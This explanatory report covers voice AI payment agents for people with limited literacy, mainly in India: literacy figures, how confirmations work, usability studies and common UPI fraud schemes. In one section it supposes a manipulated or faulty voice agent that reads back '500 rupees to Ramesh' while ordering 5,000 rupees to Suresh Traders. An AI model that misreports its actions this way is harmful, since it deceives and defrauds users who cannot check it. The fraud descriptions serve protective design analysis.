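# Manipulation and fraud risks of voice AI agents for people with limited literacy

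## What are voice agents for people with limited literacy, and how does a payment by voice work?

A voice agent is software that understands speech, uses a language model to work out what the speaker wants, answers aloud and can take actions such as starting a payment. Banks, payment networks and advice services have begun to offer voice agents to people who read little or not at all. Much of this is happening in India, where hundreds of millions of people already send money by phone and a very large number of adults cannot comfortably read payment apps.

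Someone who can't make sense of a banking app can still say "send 500 rupees to Rahul". But a user who can't read has no easy way to check what she hears. She has to trust the agent, or whoever is calling, about how much money she is sending and where it is going. That leaves her open to fraudulent callers, cloned voices, agents that push a product, and ordinary software mistakes.

### Who has limited literacy

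Limited literacy is a wider category than illiteracy. It includes anyone who cannot easily read a short everyday text, even if they spent some years in school and can sign their name or recognize a familiar word. Official statistics use a narrower category. The indicator sheet for the United Nations' *Target 4.6*, part of its education goals, defines a literate person as someone who can read and write, with understanding, a short, simple statement about everyday life. Most countries ask people whether they can do this, or ask one member of the household about the rest. Some household surveys now ask respondents to read a simple sentence. Both methods give a yes-or-no result, so a woman who can sound out one sentence but gets lost in a loan statement counts as literate. The United Nations acknowledges that this result does not show how well people use reading in daily life.

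By this measure, 739 million adults and young people lacked basic literacy in 2024, according to UN DESA's *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*. Two-thirds of them were women, and most lived in sub-Saharan Africa or in Central and Southern Asia. UNDP's *The words that change lives* gave the same number in September 2026.

The usual figure for people with limited literacy in India is 18 crore, or 180 million. ThePrint's *‘Mujhe EMI bharna hai’*, a report on voice banking, describes them as people who struggle to read and write even in their native languages. The figure almost certainly comes from the Education Ministry's estimate of 18.12 crore non-literate adults, which appears in NDTV's *Centre Approves New India Literacy Programme; Adult Education Now ‘Education For All’* (2022). The ministry started with the 25.76 crore non-literate adults in the 2011 census and subtracted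 the 7.64 crore whom an adult education scheme had certified as literate between 2009 and 2018, a calculation that the exam-preparation site Abhipedia reproduces. This leaves out deaths since 2011 and teenagers who have turned 15 without learning to read, and it may subtract twice anyone who earned a certificate before the census. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs the country's instant payment network, used a much higher figure of about 287 million in *Conversational Payments on UPI*, a paper it wrote shortly before launching voice payments in 2023. The 18 crore figure is therefore reliable only as an order of magnitude.

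Limited literacy is also a problem in rich countries. *Adult Literacy Is Mysteriously Declining Across Many High-Income Countries* (Das, Dhuldhoya and Sager, 2026) reports that 28% of American adults, 57 million people, are functionally illiterate, up from 18% a little over a decade earlier. Most of them can read something, but they struggle with forms, complicated scheduling messages and the directions on a prescription.

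Reading words and reading numbers are also separate skills. NPCI notes that some adults who cannot read have basic numeracy, others can handle sums of money, and others do arithmetic only by ear. Many people with limited literacy can therefore key in a PIN or recognise "500" on a screen even if they cannot read the sentence around it.

### How far reading keeps people out of mobile money

Mobile money is an account with a phone company or similar provider that people use through a phone menu, an app or a shop agent, without a bank branch. In its yearly survey, *The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026* (Storchi, 2026), the mobile operators' trade body, the GSMA, reported about 593 million accounts active in a given month of 2025. The GSMA also asked adults in seven countries who knew of a mobile money service but had no account what was stopping them. Interviewers read out possible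 reasons, and respondents could agree with as many as they liked.

| Reason for having no account (men / women) | Ethiopia | Pakistan | Bangladesh | Nigeria | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy | 38% / 43% | 46% / 41% | 24% / 34% | 32% / 33% | 11% / 11% |
| Does not know how to use mobile money | 54% / 60% | 47% / 45% | 23% / 32% | 22% / 22% | 23% / 28% |
| Trouble with the handset, or might make errors | 50% / 45% | 34% / 35% | 21% / 26% | 23% / 22% | 26% / 28% |
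| Can use a friend's or relative's account | 7% / 10% | 26% / 14% | 16% / 26% | 17% / 18% | 21% / 19% |

Based on these answers, literacy is a large barrier in Ethiopia and Pakistan and a smaller one in India. The samples ranged from 95 to 276 people of each sex per country, so the five-point gaps between men and women in Ethiopia and Pakistan could be due to chance. Nobody tested how well the respondents read. The other rows probably include some reading trouble too, since a person who cannot follow a text menu may well say that she does not know how to use the service.

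India's 11% figure is especially hard to interpret because only about a third of Indian women had heard of any mobile money service. The GSMA did not put the question to the rest, who presumably include many of those who read least. Its definition of mobile money also excludes services that only give phone access to an ordinary bank account. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI), NPCI's instant bank-to-bank network, is mainly that kind of service, so the 11% is a poor guide to who can use UPI.

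### How a voice agent works

Suppose a user says, in Hindi, "send one thousand rupees to Ramesh". Speech recognition software turns the sound into text. A language model, software trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language, then identifies the action (a payment), the payee (Ramesh) and the amount (1,000 rupees). The agent passes these details to a payment system or another program, which makes the transfer. Finally, a speech synthesiser turns the agent's written reply into speech.

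Designs differ in how they work out what the user means. NPCI's paper described software that translated the user's words into English before interpreting them, and gave the example of a system that spots keywords such as "balance" or "inquiry" to look up an account. A newer prototype, V-Pay, uses a large language model for this step. Patrika's *AI Voice Payment App* (2026) reported in July that two Indian institutes, IIIT Naya Raipur and IIIT Kurnool, were developing V-Pay for people who find mobile banking hard.

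Automated phone banking is much older than AI voice agents. Interactive voice response ("press 1 for your balance") plays recordings and accepts key presses. In March 2022 NPCI launched UPI 123Pay, which lets people with basic phones and no internet connection use UPI through such menus or a few other methods, such as placing a missed call. Users of a recorded menu have to listen to the options, remember them and press the right number. They cannot ask questions, but the bank has heard every recording in advance. A language model composes its replies as it goes, so it can explain a fee in three different ways to a confused customer, and it can also state the fee wrongly in a sentence that nobody at the bank has checked.

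### One payment in four steps

A payment by voice has four steps: instruction, confirmation, authentication and receipt.

The instruction is the spoken order. The agent has to match the name "Ramesh" to one particular account, which it may do by searching the user's contacts or asking for a phone number.

At the confirmation step, the user hears the payee and the amount and must agree before money moves. V-Pay, for example, reads both details aloud in the user's own language and waits for consent. Patrika reports that V-Pay was about 95% accurate in tests across 12 languages but does not define accuracy. If this means that the system misunderstands one order in twenty, users have to catch every one of those mistakes during the read-back. Usability experiments would need to test how well people do this when they cannot also see the details in writing.

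Authentication is proof that the right person is approving the payment, such as a PIN, a fingerprint or, in V-Pay's case, a check of the speaker's voice. It is separate from confirmation, though people easily confuse the two. A correct PIN shows that the account holder is paying, but not that she understood whom she was paying. Someone whom a fraudster has talked into a transfer will still enter a valid PIN. V-Pay checks the voice first and then reads the details back, while UPI payments ordinarily end with the PIN.

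Apps and text messages deliver a written receipt confirming that the money has been sent. In NPCI's design, the system also announces the result aloud. This helps, but the announcement comes from the same system that carried out the order.

Mistakes at any of these steps are harder to reverse on an instant payment network. Computer Weekly's *Why voice is becoming India’s next payment frontier* describes UPI as a real-time system, which served 491 million individuals and 65 million merchants by July 2025. The payee's bank credits the money within seconds, and the payer's bank generally cannot recover it without the cooperation of the payee or the payee's bank. With card payments, the card company can dispute a charge with the merchant's bank weeks later. A thief who receives an instant payment can immediately withdraw it as cash or forward it through mules, people whose accounts are used to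 pass on stolen money. The victim's best chance of recovering the money is to notice within minutes, which is hard for someone who cannot read the receipt.

### Services in use

Hello Ujjivan is the banking app of Ujjivan Small Finance Bank, which lends mostly to groups of women in informal work. The bank had assumed that text in regional languages would be enough, but when staff asked customers how they used their phones, they found that people sent voice notes and watched videos but hardly typed. The version launched in 2022 therefore pairs speech with pictures. A yellow sheet stands for the loan statement, because customers know the paper one by its colour, and a hand dropping a note into a clay pot stands for a fixed deposit. Tapping a speaker symbol plays the name of each function in one of nine languages. A later addition lets customers talk to a bot, which opens the payment page when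 they say they want to pay an instalment. Customers still complete the transaction on the screen, so the bot is closer to a guide than to an agent that pays.

ThePrint reports that Ujjivan's customers now log in once or twice a month, up from once every six months. That is a substantial increase, but the comparison has no control group, and customers who log in may still need help to pay. Not all the satisfied customers have limited literacy. The 62-year-old driver at the start of ThePrint's article had completed ten years of school and disliked banking apps.

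NPCI's own service, Hello! UPI, lets people order the payment itself by voice. NPCI designed it to work inside a UPI app or over an ordinary phone call. It began in Hindi and English, according to Forrester's *The NPCI’s Hello! UPI Is Ready To Transform Digital Payments In India*. Marca Money's *NPCI, IRCTC, CoRover launch conversational voice payment for UPI* describes a version that NPCI built with IRCTC, the railways' ticketing company, and the software firm CoRover, in which customers can speak or type the UPI ID or mobile number.

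A phone line from Bhashini, the Indian government's language-technology programme, also makes UPI payments and works from any phone, including a basic one. The user dials a dedicated number and speaks Hindi, English or Telugu. The system asks for the recipient's phone number and the amount. The bank then calls the user back to confirm the transfer, and the user only has to key in the PIN. The separate call makes it harder for a faulty or hijacked first call to fake the confirmation. But it also gets people used to approving payments on incoming calls, which fraudsters can make too.

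In sub-Saharan Africa, the largest mobile money market, with 341 million accounts active each month, the established services run on phone menus and shop agents, not voice agents. One of them, Safaricom's Pochi la Biashara in Kenya, lets small traders keep their takings separate from their personal money and gives them extra protection against customers who try to reverse a payment. This protection presumably also makes it harder for a customer who has paid the wrong trader to get the money back.

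### Slow uptake, and the case for voice

When Hello! UPI launched, Nitin Chugh, head of digital banking at the State Bank of India, the country's largest lender, thought voice could bring the next 100 million or 200 million customers onto the network, though he also warned about background noise and the lack of privacy, Deccan Herald reported in 2023. Nearly three years later, NPCI's chief executive, Dilip Asbe, acknowledged that adoption has not taken off. The Next Web's *India’s payments chief says AI will drive UPI* (2026) reported his view that voice models must become more accurate before they can be a critical part of the payment system. By then, UPI was handling more than 750 million transactions a day across all payment methods. In 2025, NPCI and the payments firm Razorpay demonstrated AI agents that pay on their own within limits agreed in advance, but a wider rollout has not followed.

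Voice agents have been more successful in sales. Navana.ai, the company behind Ujjivan's speech technology, also runs a bot for the lender Bajaj Finserv that speaks six languages and, according to ThePrint, closes 150 crore rupees (roughly $16 million) of personal loans a month. Other firms use voice agents to revive dormant accounts and identify likely borrowers. So a person with limited literacy may well first encounter a voice agent through a sales call, and only later, if ever, use one to send money.

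There are still serious reasons to offer voice payments. According to NPCI's paper, villagers who pay through a local banking agent face a fee, a journey and a wait. A phone call needs neither a smartphone nor an internet connection, and more than 370 million Indians were using basic phones when NPCI wrote the paper. Many Indian dialects have no written form, so their speakers can't use a text app in their mother tongue but could conceivably use a spoken one. Ujjivan's customers describe smaller gains, such as a family that took out and repaid a loan without visiting the branch. Amitabh Nag, who heads Bhashini, has in mind a migrant worker who earns 100 or 200 rupees a day and wants to send some of it home.

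Voice will not remove every obstacle. In the GSMA's survey, 76% of the Pakistani women without an account said they preferred cash, and 39% said their family disapproved. NPCI itself wrote that most rural users distrust digital services they have to operate alone, and fear losing money to fraud or their own mistakes. Many of them now rely on a relative, neighbour or shop agent to work the phone or account for them. A voice agent could let them pay without telling this helper their PIN or private affairs, but the helper is often the only person present who can read the screen.

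## What changes when the user cannot read the confirmation?

Researchers showed more than fifteen years ago that people with limited literacy can send money by phone if speech and pictures replace the text. Hardly anyone has studied whether those people would notice a payment going to the wrong place.

### Numbers without words

*A Comparison of Mobile Money-Transfer UIs for Non-Literate and Semi-Literate Users* (Medhi, Gautama and Toyama, 2009) is still the fullest account of how people with limited literacy deal with receipts. It reports 90 interviews from India, Kenya, the Philippines and South Africa. The participants were mostly domestic workers and daily labourers with at most eight years of school. Forty did not use a mobile phone, and only 16 had ever used mobile banking. The interviewers also asked them to try tasks such as calling a friend or sending a relative a small sum. At first,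 56 of the 90 could not navigate nested menus, and 48 did not realise that a list could continue below the bottom of the screen.

All the banking services in the study confirmed payments by text message. Most participants struggled with the words, but almost all could pick out the numbers and knew what they meant. Receipts that covered several transactions still confused them.

The study cannot separate weak reading from unfamiliarity with English. The messages were in English, except that Kenya's M-PESA also used Kiswahili, and most participants were not fluent in English. A schoolteacher who read only Kannada would have had the same trouble. It is also unsurprising that almost all participants could read the numbers, because the researchers had deliberately recruited people with some number skills.

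National surveys in Myanmar and Côte d'Ivoire were less encouraging. *Measuring Numeracy for Financial Inclusion* (Matthews, 2019) describes tests of about 3,000 people aged 15 and over in each country. Interviewers read out an amount in local currency, worth about $79 in one country and $19 in the other, and asked respondents to find it among five written numbers. In Myanmar 36% failed, and in Côte d'Ivoire 45% did. *Financial Innumeracy*, an article from CGAP, which funded the tests, reports that 26% in Myanmar and 30% in Côte d'Ivoire chose a number of the wrong order of magnitude, such as 1,750 or 107,500 for a spoken 10,750.

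This is nearly the same task as checking a voice agent's read-back against a figure on a screen. The hard part is place value, the rule by which the zeros in 5,000 make the 5 mean five thousand. People who get this wrong can often read each digit correctly.

Rupee payments usually have fewer digits than the five- and six-digit sums in these surveys, but the problem exists in India too. During fieldwork for MicroSave's *Mobile Wallet Design for Oral Users* (2017), researchers met many people who could read and write but could not read "5025". Such a person may not know whether to type 500, 5000 or 50000 to send her mother five thousand rupees. The longer MicroSave report on the same project found that most "oral" adults, its term for people who are illiterate or newly literate, could not decode numbers of four or more digits, such as 5,045 and 5,405. So fewer people can read payment amounts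 than can read the digits on a phone keypad.

### Paying without text

After the interviews, Medhi and her co-authors ran an experiment with 58 adults from five slum communities in Bangalore. Some could not read at all, and others could write their names and read isolated words. The researchers told each participant that a sibling in another town urgently needed money and that the task was to send 400 rupees.

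Each person tried one of three designs, which all followed the same steps. One used text menus in Kannada, the local language. Another was a phone call in which participants spoke their choices. The third combined hand-drawn pictures with recorded spoken instructions, and participants replied by pressing keys.

| Design | Finished the transfer | Average time, finishers only | Average prompts from the researcher, finishers only |
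|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| Speech alone | 13 of 18 | 5.2 minutes | 4 |
| Pictures and speech | 20 of 20 | 13 minutes | 14 |

Speech was faster because talking on the phone was familiar. People using the picture design hesitated over every key because they were afraid of breaking the handset, but they all eventually finished with the help of the pictures and an introductory video. Those who failed on the phone call did not understand what mobile banking was, did not know the banking terms, or did not realise that they were talking to a machine. Some kept answering the recording with "What, Sir?" All seven people who had previously used automated phone lines finished.

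The averages make speech look slightly better than it was because they leave out the five people who gave up. *Designing Mobile Interfaces for Novice and Low-Literacy Users* (Medhi, Patnaik and colleagues, 2011), a longer article, includes them and gives medians of 6 minutes for speech and 11 for pictures.

A current voice agent would probably have helped some of the five, because it can explain a term or respond sensibly to "What, Sir?". It would also make mistakes that the 2009 system could not. That system never misheard anyone, because an experimenter in another office listened to each call and played the right recording. The researchers counted a transfer as a success if the participant reached the end, and as a failure if the participant gave up or got lost in the wrong menu. They did not insert wrong names or amounts to test whether participants would object.

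The 2011 article added a trial in which thirteen health workers and hospital staff in Gujarat reported tuberculosis patients' symptoms by electronic form, by text message and by phone to a live operator who typed in the answers. The error rate was 4.2% with forms, 4.5% with text messages and 0.45% with the operator. The operator's rate reflects a single error, so the roughly tenfold difference is imprecise. All thirteen participants could read and none was making a payment, so the result is at best a hint that a human on the line would help people with limited literacy.

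That one error happened when the operator copied the participant's report into a spreadsheet, even though the operator repeated answers aloud before entering them. Repeating an answer lets the caller check what the operator heard, but not what the operator then typed.

Later designs for people with limited literacy mostly combine pictures with speech, or replace digits with something more familiar. The wallet in the 2017 MicroSave project showed the balance as a countable pile of banknotes. Twenty people in three villages in Uttar Pradesh tried to send money with a prototype, and all of them succeeded, six without an error. FinDev Gateway (2019) published a description of a similar approach in Pakistan, where designers treat the picture version of a mobile money app as another language setting.

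Pictures also have limits. Tandon, Siri and colleagues (2019) found in *Designing a financial management smartphone app for users with mixed literacies* that familiar information such as past payments was easy to convey to everyone, but the status of a loan was hard. A payment confirmation seems easy to convey because it contains one person and one amount, while fees, instalments and interest seem harder, like the status of a loan.

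In *First Impressions from Comparing Form-Based and Conversational Interfaces for Public Service Access*, Chaitra, Voora and colleagues (2025) compared a government app for finding welfare schemes with their own voice app, which runs on GPT-4o. The 15 participants were cleaners, guards and hostel attendants at an Indian university, whose education ranged from no schooling to a diploma. All 15 got a list of schemes from the voice app, in 49 seconds on average. Only nine got one from the government app, in 118 seconds on average. The government app had no Telugu version.

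Some participants found the synthetic voice hard to follow, especially when a weak connection forced the app to use a cruder one. They could use a written transcript instead, but that does not help someone who cannot read it. The study timed people until a list appeared and asked which app they preferred, but it did not test whether they could tell a good answer from a bad one.

*Toward Accessible Mobile Money* (2026) describes a voice system for people with visual impairments that cut the time for a transfer from 40–60 seconds to 12–15 and raised the success rate from 65–75% to over 90%. The designers attribute part of the time saved to having the software handle the confirmation. That is convenient if the transfer is right, but confirmation is also the user's last chance to stop a wrong one.

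### Hearing a mistake

No published study appears to have measured how often people with limited literacy object when they hear a wrong payee or amount. *Usability and User Experience of Mobile Applications*, a study set in Nigeria, reports that there is little research on functionally illiterate users of banking apps. The closest evidence comes from dictation, where people speak a sentence and then listen to what the software transcribed.

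Listeners often miss errors when software reads back what it heard. In Hong and Findlater's laboratory study, *Identifying speech input errors through audio-only interaction* (2018), participants missed more than half of the recognition errors. For *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024), Nowrin and Vertanen tested 48 native English speakers online. Participants read out a sentence, heard the software's version once and said whether the two matched. At normal speed they answered correctly 80% of the time, but many of the sentences contained no error. When they had to mark the mistakes, with the words of the original sentence in front of them, they found 49%. They also found 49% of substitutions, where one word replaces another, as "Suresh" might replace "Ramesh". Even so, 94% of participants agreed that errors were easy to identify at normal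 speed.

Users might do better with a payment read-back than the dictation volunteers did, because it is short and a woman who has just said "Ramesh" knows what to listen for. But she may also be standing in a noisy market with a cheap phone, and unlike the volunteers she has no written sentence to compare with what she hears. Only an experiment with such users would show whether these disadvantages outweigh the advantages.

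Speech is probably harder to check than writing. Text stays on the screen, so a reader can recheck the amount and the name as often as she likes, or hand the phone to someone else. A spoken confirmation is over in two or three seconds. The user can ask to hear it again, but Hong and Findlater found that pauses between words helped listeners catch errors and repetition did not. Speech also comes in a fixed order, so the user has to remember "five thousand" while she listens for the name, and compare both with what she asked for moments earlier.

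Remembering a spoken confirmation may be harder for someone who never learned to read. Smalle, Szmalec and colleagues (2019), in *Literacy improves short-term serial recall of spoken verbal but not visuospatial items*, compared 20 illiterate adults with 20 literate adults of similar background. The literate group was better at recalling spoken items in order, but not at recalling items laid out in space. *A Review about Functional Illiteracy* also lists several studies in which illiterate adults did poorly on standard tests of working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it. One of them attributed the gap to literacy itself rather than schooling. The review also notes that oral cultures are good at preserving songs over the long term. Anyone may be able to remember one name and one amount easily, but it is much harder to remember a fee, a due date and a penalty that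 a voice agent lists in one breath.

Other people can overhear a spoken confirmation. *The Role of User-Agent Interactions on Mobile Money Practices in Kenya and Tanzania* (Sowon, Luhanga and colleagues, 2023) draws on 72 interviews in the two countries. Some mobile money customers split a large withdrawal between several shops, or travelled to a town where nobody knew them, because a shop agent who knew the amount might tip off a robber. Others were ashamed of how little they were withdrawing. The researchers did not select participants by literacy, but a phone that announces "five thousand rupees" in a shop would reveal the amount whether or not the user can read. A user who turns the volume down or cuts the read-back short for privacy also loses the chance to check the transaction.

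### A check the agent does not control

Even if the user heard every word of the read-back, remembered it and compared it with what she wanted, the read-back would still have a weakness because it comes from the agent.

If a voice agent mishears the user and puts the wrong details in the order, an accurate read-back exposes the mistake, and an attentive user can reject the order. But the agent may also send the bank a different order from the one it reads aloud, because of a software fault or because an attacker has manipulated it. The read-back then sounds correct, so the user cannot catch the error by listening more carefully.

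To catch the second kind of mistake, the user needs a confirmation that reaches her by a route the agent does not control, such as one on the bank's own screen. The screen shows the order the bank received, so any difference between what the agent told her and what it ordered is visible before she enters her PIN.

A confirmation's independence depends on its source, not its format. If the agent's app draws the screen from the agent's own data, the text deserves no more trust than the voice. A fraudster can also send a false text message. A spoken confirmation can be independent if the bank reads out the payee and amount from its own record, for example on a separate call like the one Bhashini's phone line uses. The MicroSave researchers made a similar point when they warned against treating voice as a "magic bullet". They argued that, for safety, users need two kinds of input they understand,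 such as banknotes and voice, so that they can compare them. Banks have put most of their independent confirmations in writing, which leaves people who cannot read without one.

A confirmation screen protects only people who check it, and people who can read may tap through a payment screen without looking. *(Mis-)Informed Consent* (2026) reports that people with limited literacy often find their way around apps by icons and memorised gestures, so pressing a confirmation button can become another memorised gesture. This weakens the case for the bank's screen, but it doesn't make the agent's read-back a reliable check. A reader who grows suspicious, or who is sending an unusually large sum, can stop and read the screen, while a non-reader can only ask the same agent again.

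Even before voice agents, people who could not read had no reliable way to check a transaction. They depended on other people, with mixed results. CGAP's *Digital Finance and Illiteracy* draws on more than 30 interviews with customers and shop agents in Uganda. Customers who could not read handed their phone to the shop agent, who entered the PIN, made the withdrawal and kept an extra "office fee" of 1,000 shillings, about $0.27. The customers knew the fee was not official. The correct charges usually hung on the shop wall, but customers could not read them and did not feel able to object. Being able to read a record helps people notice a wrong charge and gives them something to point to when they dispute it.

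### 500 rupees to Ramesh

Suppose a woman tells her voice agent to send 500 rupees to Ramesh. The agent answers, "500 rupees to Ramesh. Shall I go ahead?" But it has sent the bank an order to pay 5,000 rupees to Suresh Traders. Before she enters her PIN, the bank's screen displays "₹5,000 to Suresh Traders". If she cannot read the screen, she has only the agent's spoken confirmation to go on.

If she can read words and numbers, she can see that both the amount and the payee are wrong. If she reads only digits, she can see that the amount is wrong, provided she can tell 500 from 5,000. She may not be able to, since many people in Myanmar and Côte d'Ivoire picked a number with a digit too many or too few. If she can read neither words nor numbers, she cannot see either error, and she enters her PIN after hearing the right name and amount.

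Small changes to the example produce different results. The table shows the most that an attentive user could catch before paying.

| What the agent says | What the bank's screen shows | Reader | Digit-reader | Non-reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "5,000 rupees to Suresh Traders" | ₹5,000 to Suresh Traders | Both mistakes | Both, by ear | Both, by ear |
| "500 rupees to Ramesh" | ₹5,000 to Suresh Traders | Both mistakes | The amount | Nothing |
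| "500 rupees to Ramesh" | ₹500 to Suresh Traders | The payee | Nothing | Nothing |

In the first row, the agent has misheard the user but reports its order accurately, so all three users have a chance to notice the mistake. The last row is the most worrying for users who can read only digits, because they cannot detect a thief who changes the payee but not the amount.

Showing the payee's phone number next to the name might partly close that gap. Many of the people Medhi and her co-authors interviewed dialled every number from scratch because they could not use the phone's address book, so some users probably know the numbers of close relatives by heart. The number would not help them check a payment to a shop or a new acquaintance.

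### Checking afterwards

After the money has gone, a user who can read has another chance to catch the fraud in the bank's text message. A user who can read only numbers may notice that her balance is 5,000 rupees lower. A user who cannot read at all has to ask somebody else. In Uganda, customers who could not read took each message to a trusted relative who could, and felt unable to send money to another person on their own. A relative is a good independent check, but only when he is nearby.

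Some people check by asking the payee. Sowon and colleagues interviewed 36 Tanzanians and 36 Kenyans. Eighteen of the Tanzanians but only one of the Kenyans mentioned getting the recipient to confirm, in person or by phone, that the money had arrived. Another 14 Tanzanians and four Kenyans relied on the shop agent's word, which has the same weakness as a read-back because whoever made the payment is also vouching for it. Some customers had a shop agent deposit cash straight into someone else's account, to save a fee or avoid a typing error. The notifications then went to the shop agent, and the customer had no proof of the payment.

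Cash, like a phone call, can confirm a transfer to someone who cannot read the confirmation message. In a comment on CGAP's article about numeracy, Stuart Rutherford described families in central Bangladesh who had mobile money accounts but still collected their transfers over the counter. A son in Singapore phones his mother to tell her to expect 10,000 taka. When the shop agent counts out 10,000 taka, she knows the transfer was correct without reading anything.

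The son's call is an independent check that requires no reading. But it protects the person receiving the money, and only because she knew what to expect. The woman sending 500 rupees to Ramesh can also phone him, but by the time she learns that nothing has arrived, the bank has already credited Suresh Traders.

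## How does fraud already reach these users through mobile payments?

In the last example, the money went to Suresh Traders because the voice agent was faulty or hijacked. Fraudsters get people to send money to the wrong account every day without AI, usually by persuading them to approve the payment themselves. This is called authorised payment fraud, and because the PIN is genuine, the payment looks normal to the bank. Some schemes work only if the victim misreads the screen or doesn't read it at all, while others need only a convincing phone call.

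### How much fraud there is

Mobile money customers moved $2.1 trillion in 2025 through services with 593 million active monthly accounts. Storchi reports that more than a quarter of the providers in the GSMA's survey said fraud by consumers and agents did the most financial damage to customers. Storchi also cites a 2024 GSMA study that ranked types of fraud by how common they were, with identity fraud at 90%, social engineering (tricking people into handing over money or secrets) at 88%, and fraud by insiders at 87%. These scores are probably the shares of providers that had seen each type, since they add up to far more than 100% and so cannot be shares of all cases. They are a poor guide to how much money customers lost to each type.

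India publishes more precise figures, though for UPI rather than mobile money. The table combines three government replies to questions in Parliament: the Ministry of Finance's *Rise of UPI Frauds* (2024) and *Rise in Cybercrimes and Fraud linked to UPI* (2025), and a later reply covered in Kashmir Life's *UPI Frauds Spike to Rs 3867 Crore* (2026). The last column divides the number of frauds by the number of payments. The payment counts come from Prokerala's *Nearly 55.5 crore users onboarded on UPI by June* (2026). A crore is ten million.

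| Financial year (April to March) | Reported UPI frauds | Amount, crore rupees | Frauds per million payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 195,000 | 111 | – |
| 2021–22 | 407,000 | 242 | 8.9 |
| 2022–23 | 725,000 | 573 | 8.7 |
| 2023–24 | 1,342,000 | 1,087 | 10.2 |
| 2024–25 | 1,264,000 | 981 | 6.8 |
| 2025–26, to 15 March | 1,629,000 | 1,226 | about 7 |

The number of frauds has quadrupled since 2021–22, but the number of payments has grown even faster. Because people use UPI so often, seven frauds per million payments amounted to roughly one reported fraud for every 340 registered users in the latest year.

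The average loss is about 7,500 rupees ($80). *Who is protecting us?* (Jain, Varanasi and Dell, 2021) studied street vendors in Delhi, Mumbai and Hyderabad who took in 400 to 1,000 rupees a day before costs. A loss of that size would equal one to three weeks of their takings.

On the central bank's count, used in the table, fraud rose by 85% in 2023–24. Some papers describe a much larger rise. *To Pay or Not to Pay?* (2026), a study of how Indians decide whether to approve a UPI payment, gives 95,000 cases for 2022–23 and 1.34 million for the following year, a fourteenfold increase, but the two figures come from different counts. The lower one is from an older count that the government gave to Parliament. Fortune India (2023) reported it as 95,402 cases up to 23 February 2023, more than a month before the financial year ended. For 2021–22, the older count had 84,274 cases and the central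 bank's had 407,000. Even the central bank's figures may exaggerate the growth, since the ministry attributed the increase between 2020–21 and 2022–23 to fuller reporting by some large banks and payment firms.

TaxGuru's *Rise in Digital Payment Frauds* (2026) reproduces a third official count, from an August 2026 reply, of only 355 UPI frauds for 2025–26. Under rules from July 2024, banks' returns to the central bank include only payments that the banks conclude were frauds against themselves. When a caller tricks a customer into paying, the customer loses the money, so her case would normally not appear.

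UPI fraud is also a small part of what Indians lose online. *Panel turns heat on big tech* (Singh, 2026) reports that they made about 2.8 million complaints of cyber fraud in 2025 and reported losing 22,495 crore rupees (about $2.4 billion). Losses were about the same in 2024, judging by the two-year total of 45,344 crore in The New Indian Express' *Over 80 per cent of India's cyber fraud losses since 2020* (2026). Fake investments accounted for three-quarters of the money lost in 2025, and the average loss per complaint was about 80,000 rupees, ten times the average for UPI fraud. People with limited literacy probably make up few of the investment victims because they tend to have less to invest, so the UPI figures are a better guide to their losses.

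### How the schemes work

*To Pay or Not to Pay?* sorts UPI fraud into four schemes, based on 60 web pages where people described their experiences. In all four, the fraudster starts by contacting the victim, for example by phone or text. People who write such posts can read well, so the list may miss schemes aimed at people who can't.

One scheme uses UPI payment requests. A payee sends a request, and it appears on the payer's phone with an amount and a prompt for the PIN. The fraudster calls, says he works for a well-known company and offers the victim a refund or a prize. Then he sends a request for, say, 2,000 rupees and tells her to enter her PIN to collect the money. Nobody needs a PIN to receive money on UPI, and entering it sends him the 2,000 rupees. NPCI told banks to stop processing requests between individuals from October 2025, but businesses can still send them.

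Fake payment screens rely on the same confusion. The fraudster talks the victim through a transaction that seems to receive money but sends it.

A payment QR code can contain an amount as well as an account. In altered QR code fraud, the fraudster gives the victim a code for more than the agreed price and distracts her while she scans it, so that she enters her PIN without looking at the amount.

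In the remaining scheme, the fraudster registers a UPI ID that resembles the name of a trusted company such as Amazon, so the victim sees a familiar name and pays.

Some fraudsters forge a receipt instead. *Easy Come, Easy Go* (Doğan, Gilbert and Kotut, 2025) collected 89 scams through an online survey of 73 Kenyans. The most common type, with 32 reports, was a fake M-PESA text message. A typical one tells the customer that she has received 2,850 shillings, gives her new balance as "locked" and asks her to click a link. Fraudsters use such messages to steal login details. Jain and her co-authors found a simpler version in India, where customers faked the payment message and left with the goods. The vendors were easy to deceive because they mostly relied on text messages to confirm payment.

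Fraudsters can deceive people with a phone call alone. *Consumer Protection in Digital Financial Services* (Sharma, Murthy and Khanna, 2026), a submission to a United Nations meeting on behalf of the Indian consumer group VOICE, describes the usual scripts. In one, the caller says that someone has broken into the victim's account and that she must move her money to a "safe account" at once. In another, the caller says her account will stop working unless she completes an identity check by sending a test payment. Other callers pretend to be a relative in medical or legal trouble, now sometimes with a cloned voice. In Pakistan, fraudsters also pose as officials of the Benazir Income Support Programme, which pays cash benefits to poor women. They typically say a payment is waiting and ask for a fee or account details to release it.

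The table shows what an attentive victim could notice before losing money.

| Scheme | What the victim believes | What a reader could notice | What a digit-reader could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment request | A refund or prize is arriving | Words showing that she is paying | Nothing, because the amount matches the promise |
| Fake payment screen | Money is coming in | Words showing that she is paying | Nothing, because the amount matches the promise |
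| Altered QR code | She is paying the agreed price | The higher amount | The higher amount, if she understands place value |
| Look-alike name | She is paying a company she trusts | A small difference in the name | Nothing |
| Forged text message | Money has arrived | An unofficial sender, or a missing balance | An unofficial number, or an unchanged balance |
| Call asking for a transfer | The caller is an official or a relative | A payee name that doesn't fit the story | Nothing |
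| Call asking for a PIN | The caller works for the bank | Nothing | Nothing |

Payment requests and fake payment screens are especially dangerous for people who can read only digits, because they can't read the words that contradict the caller's story but can read the number that supports it. A woman who was promised 2,000 rupees sees "2,000" and trusts the caller more.

A look-alike name, by contrast, is meant to fool people who can read. A fraudster who knows that his victim can't read can use any name.

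Reading the screen protects users only partly, even when the screen reveals the fraud. In *To Pay or Not to Pay?*, 46 Indians familiar with UPI tried a mix of honest and fraudulent payments in a simulated app. When the app gave no warnings, they made the right choice only 65% of the time.

An honest voice agent could help with several of these schemes by saying "You are about to pay 2,000 rupees" before asking for the PIN, so that a user who cannot read the screen knows she is sending money and how much. But the fraudster may still be on the line, and the victim would have to decide whether to believe the brief warning or the man who has been reassuring her for ten minutes.

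### What victims describe

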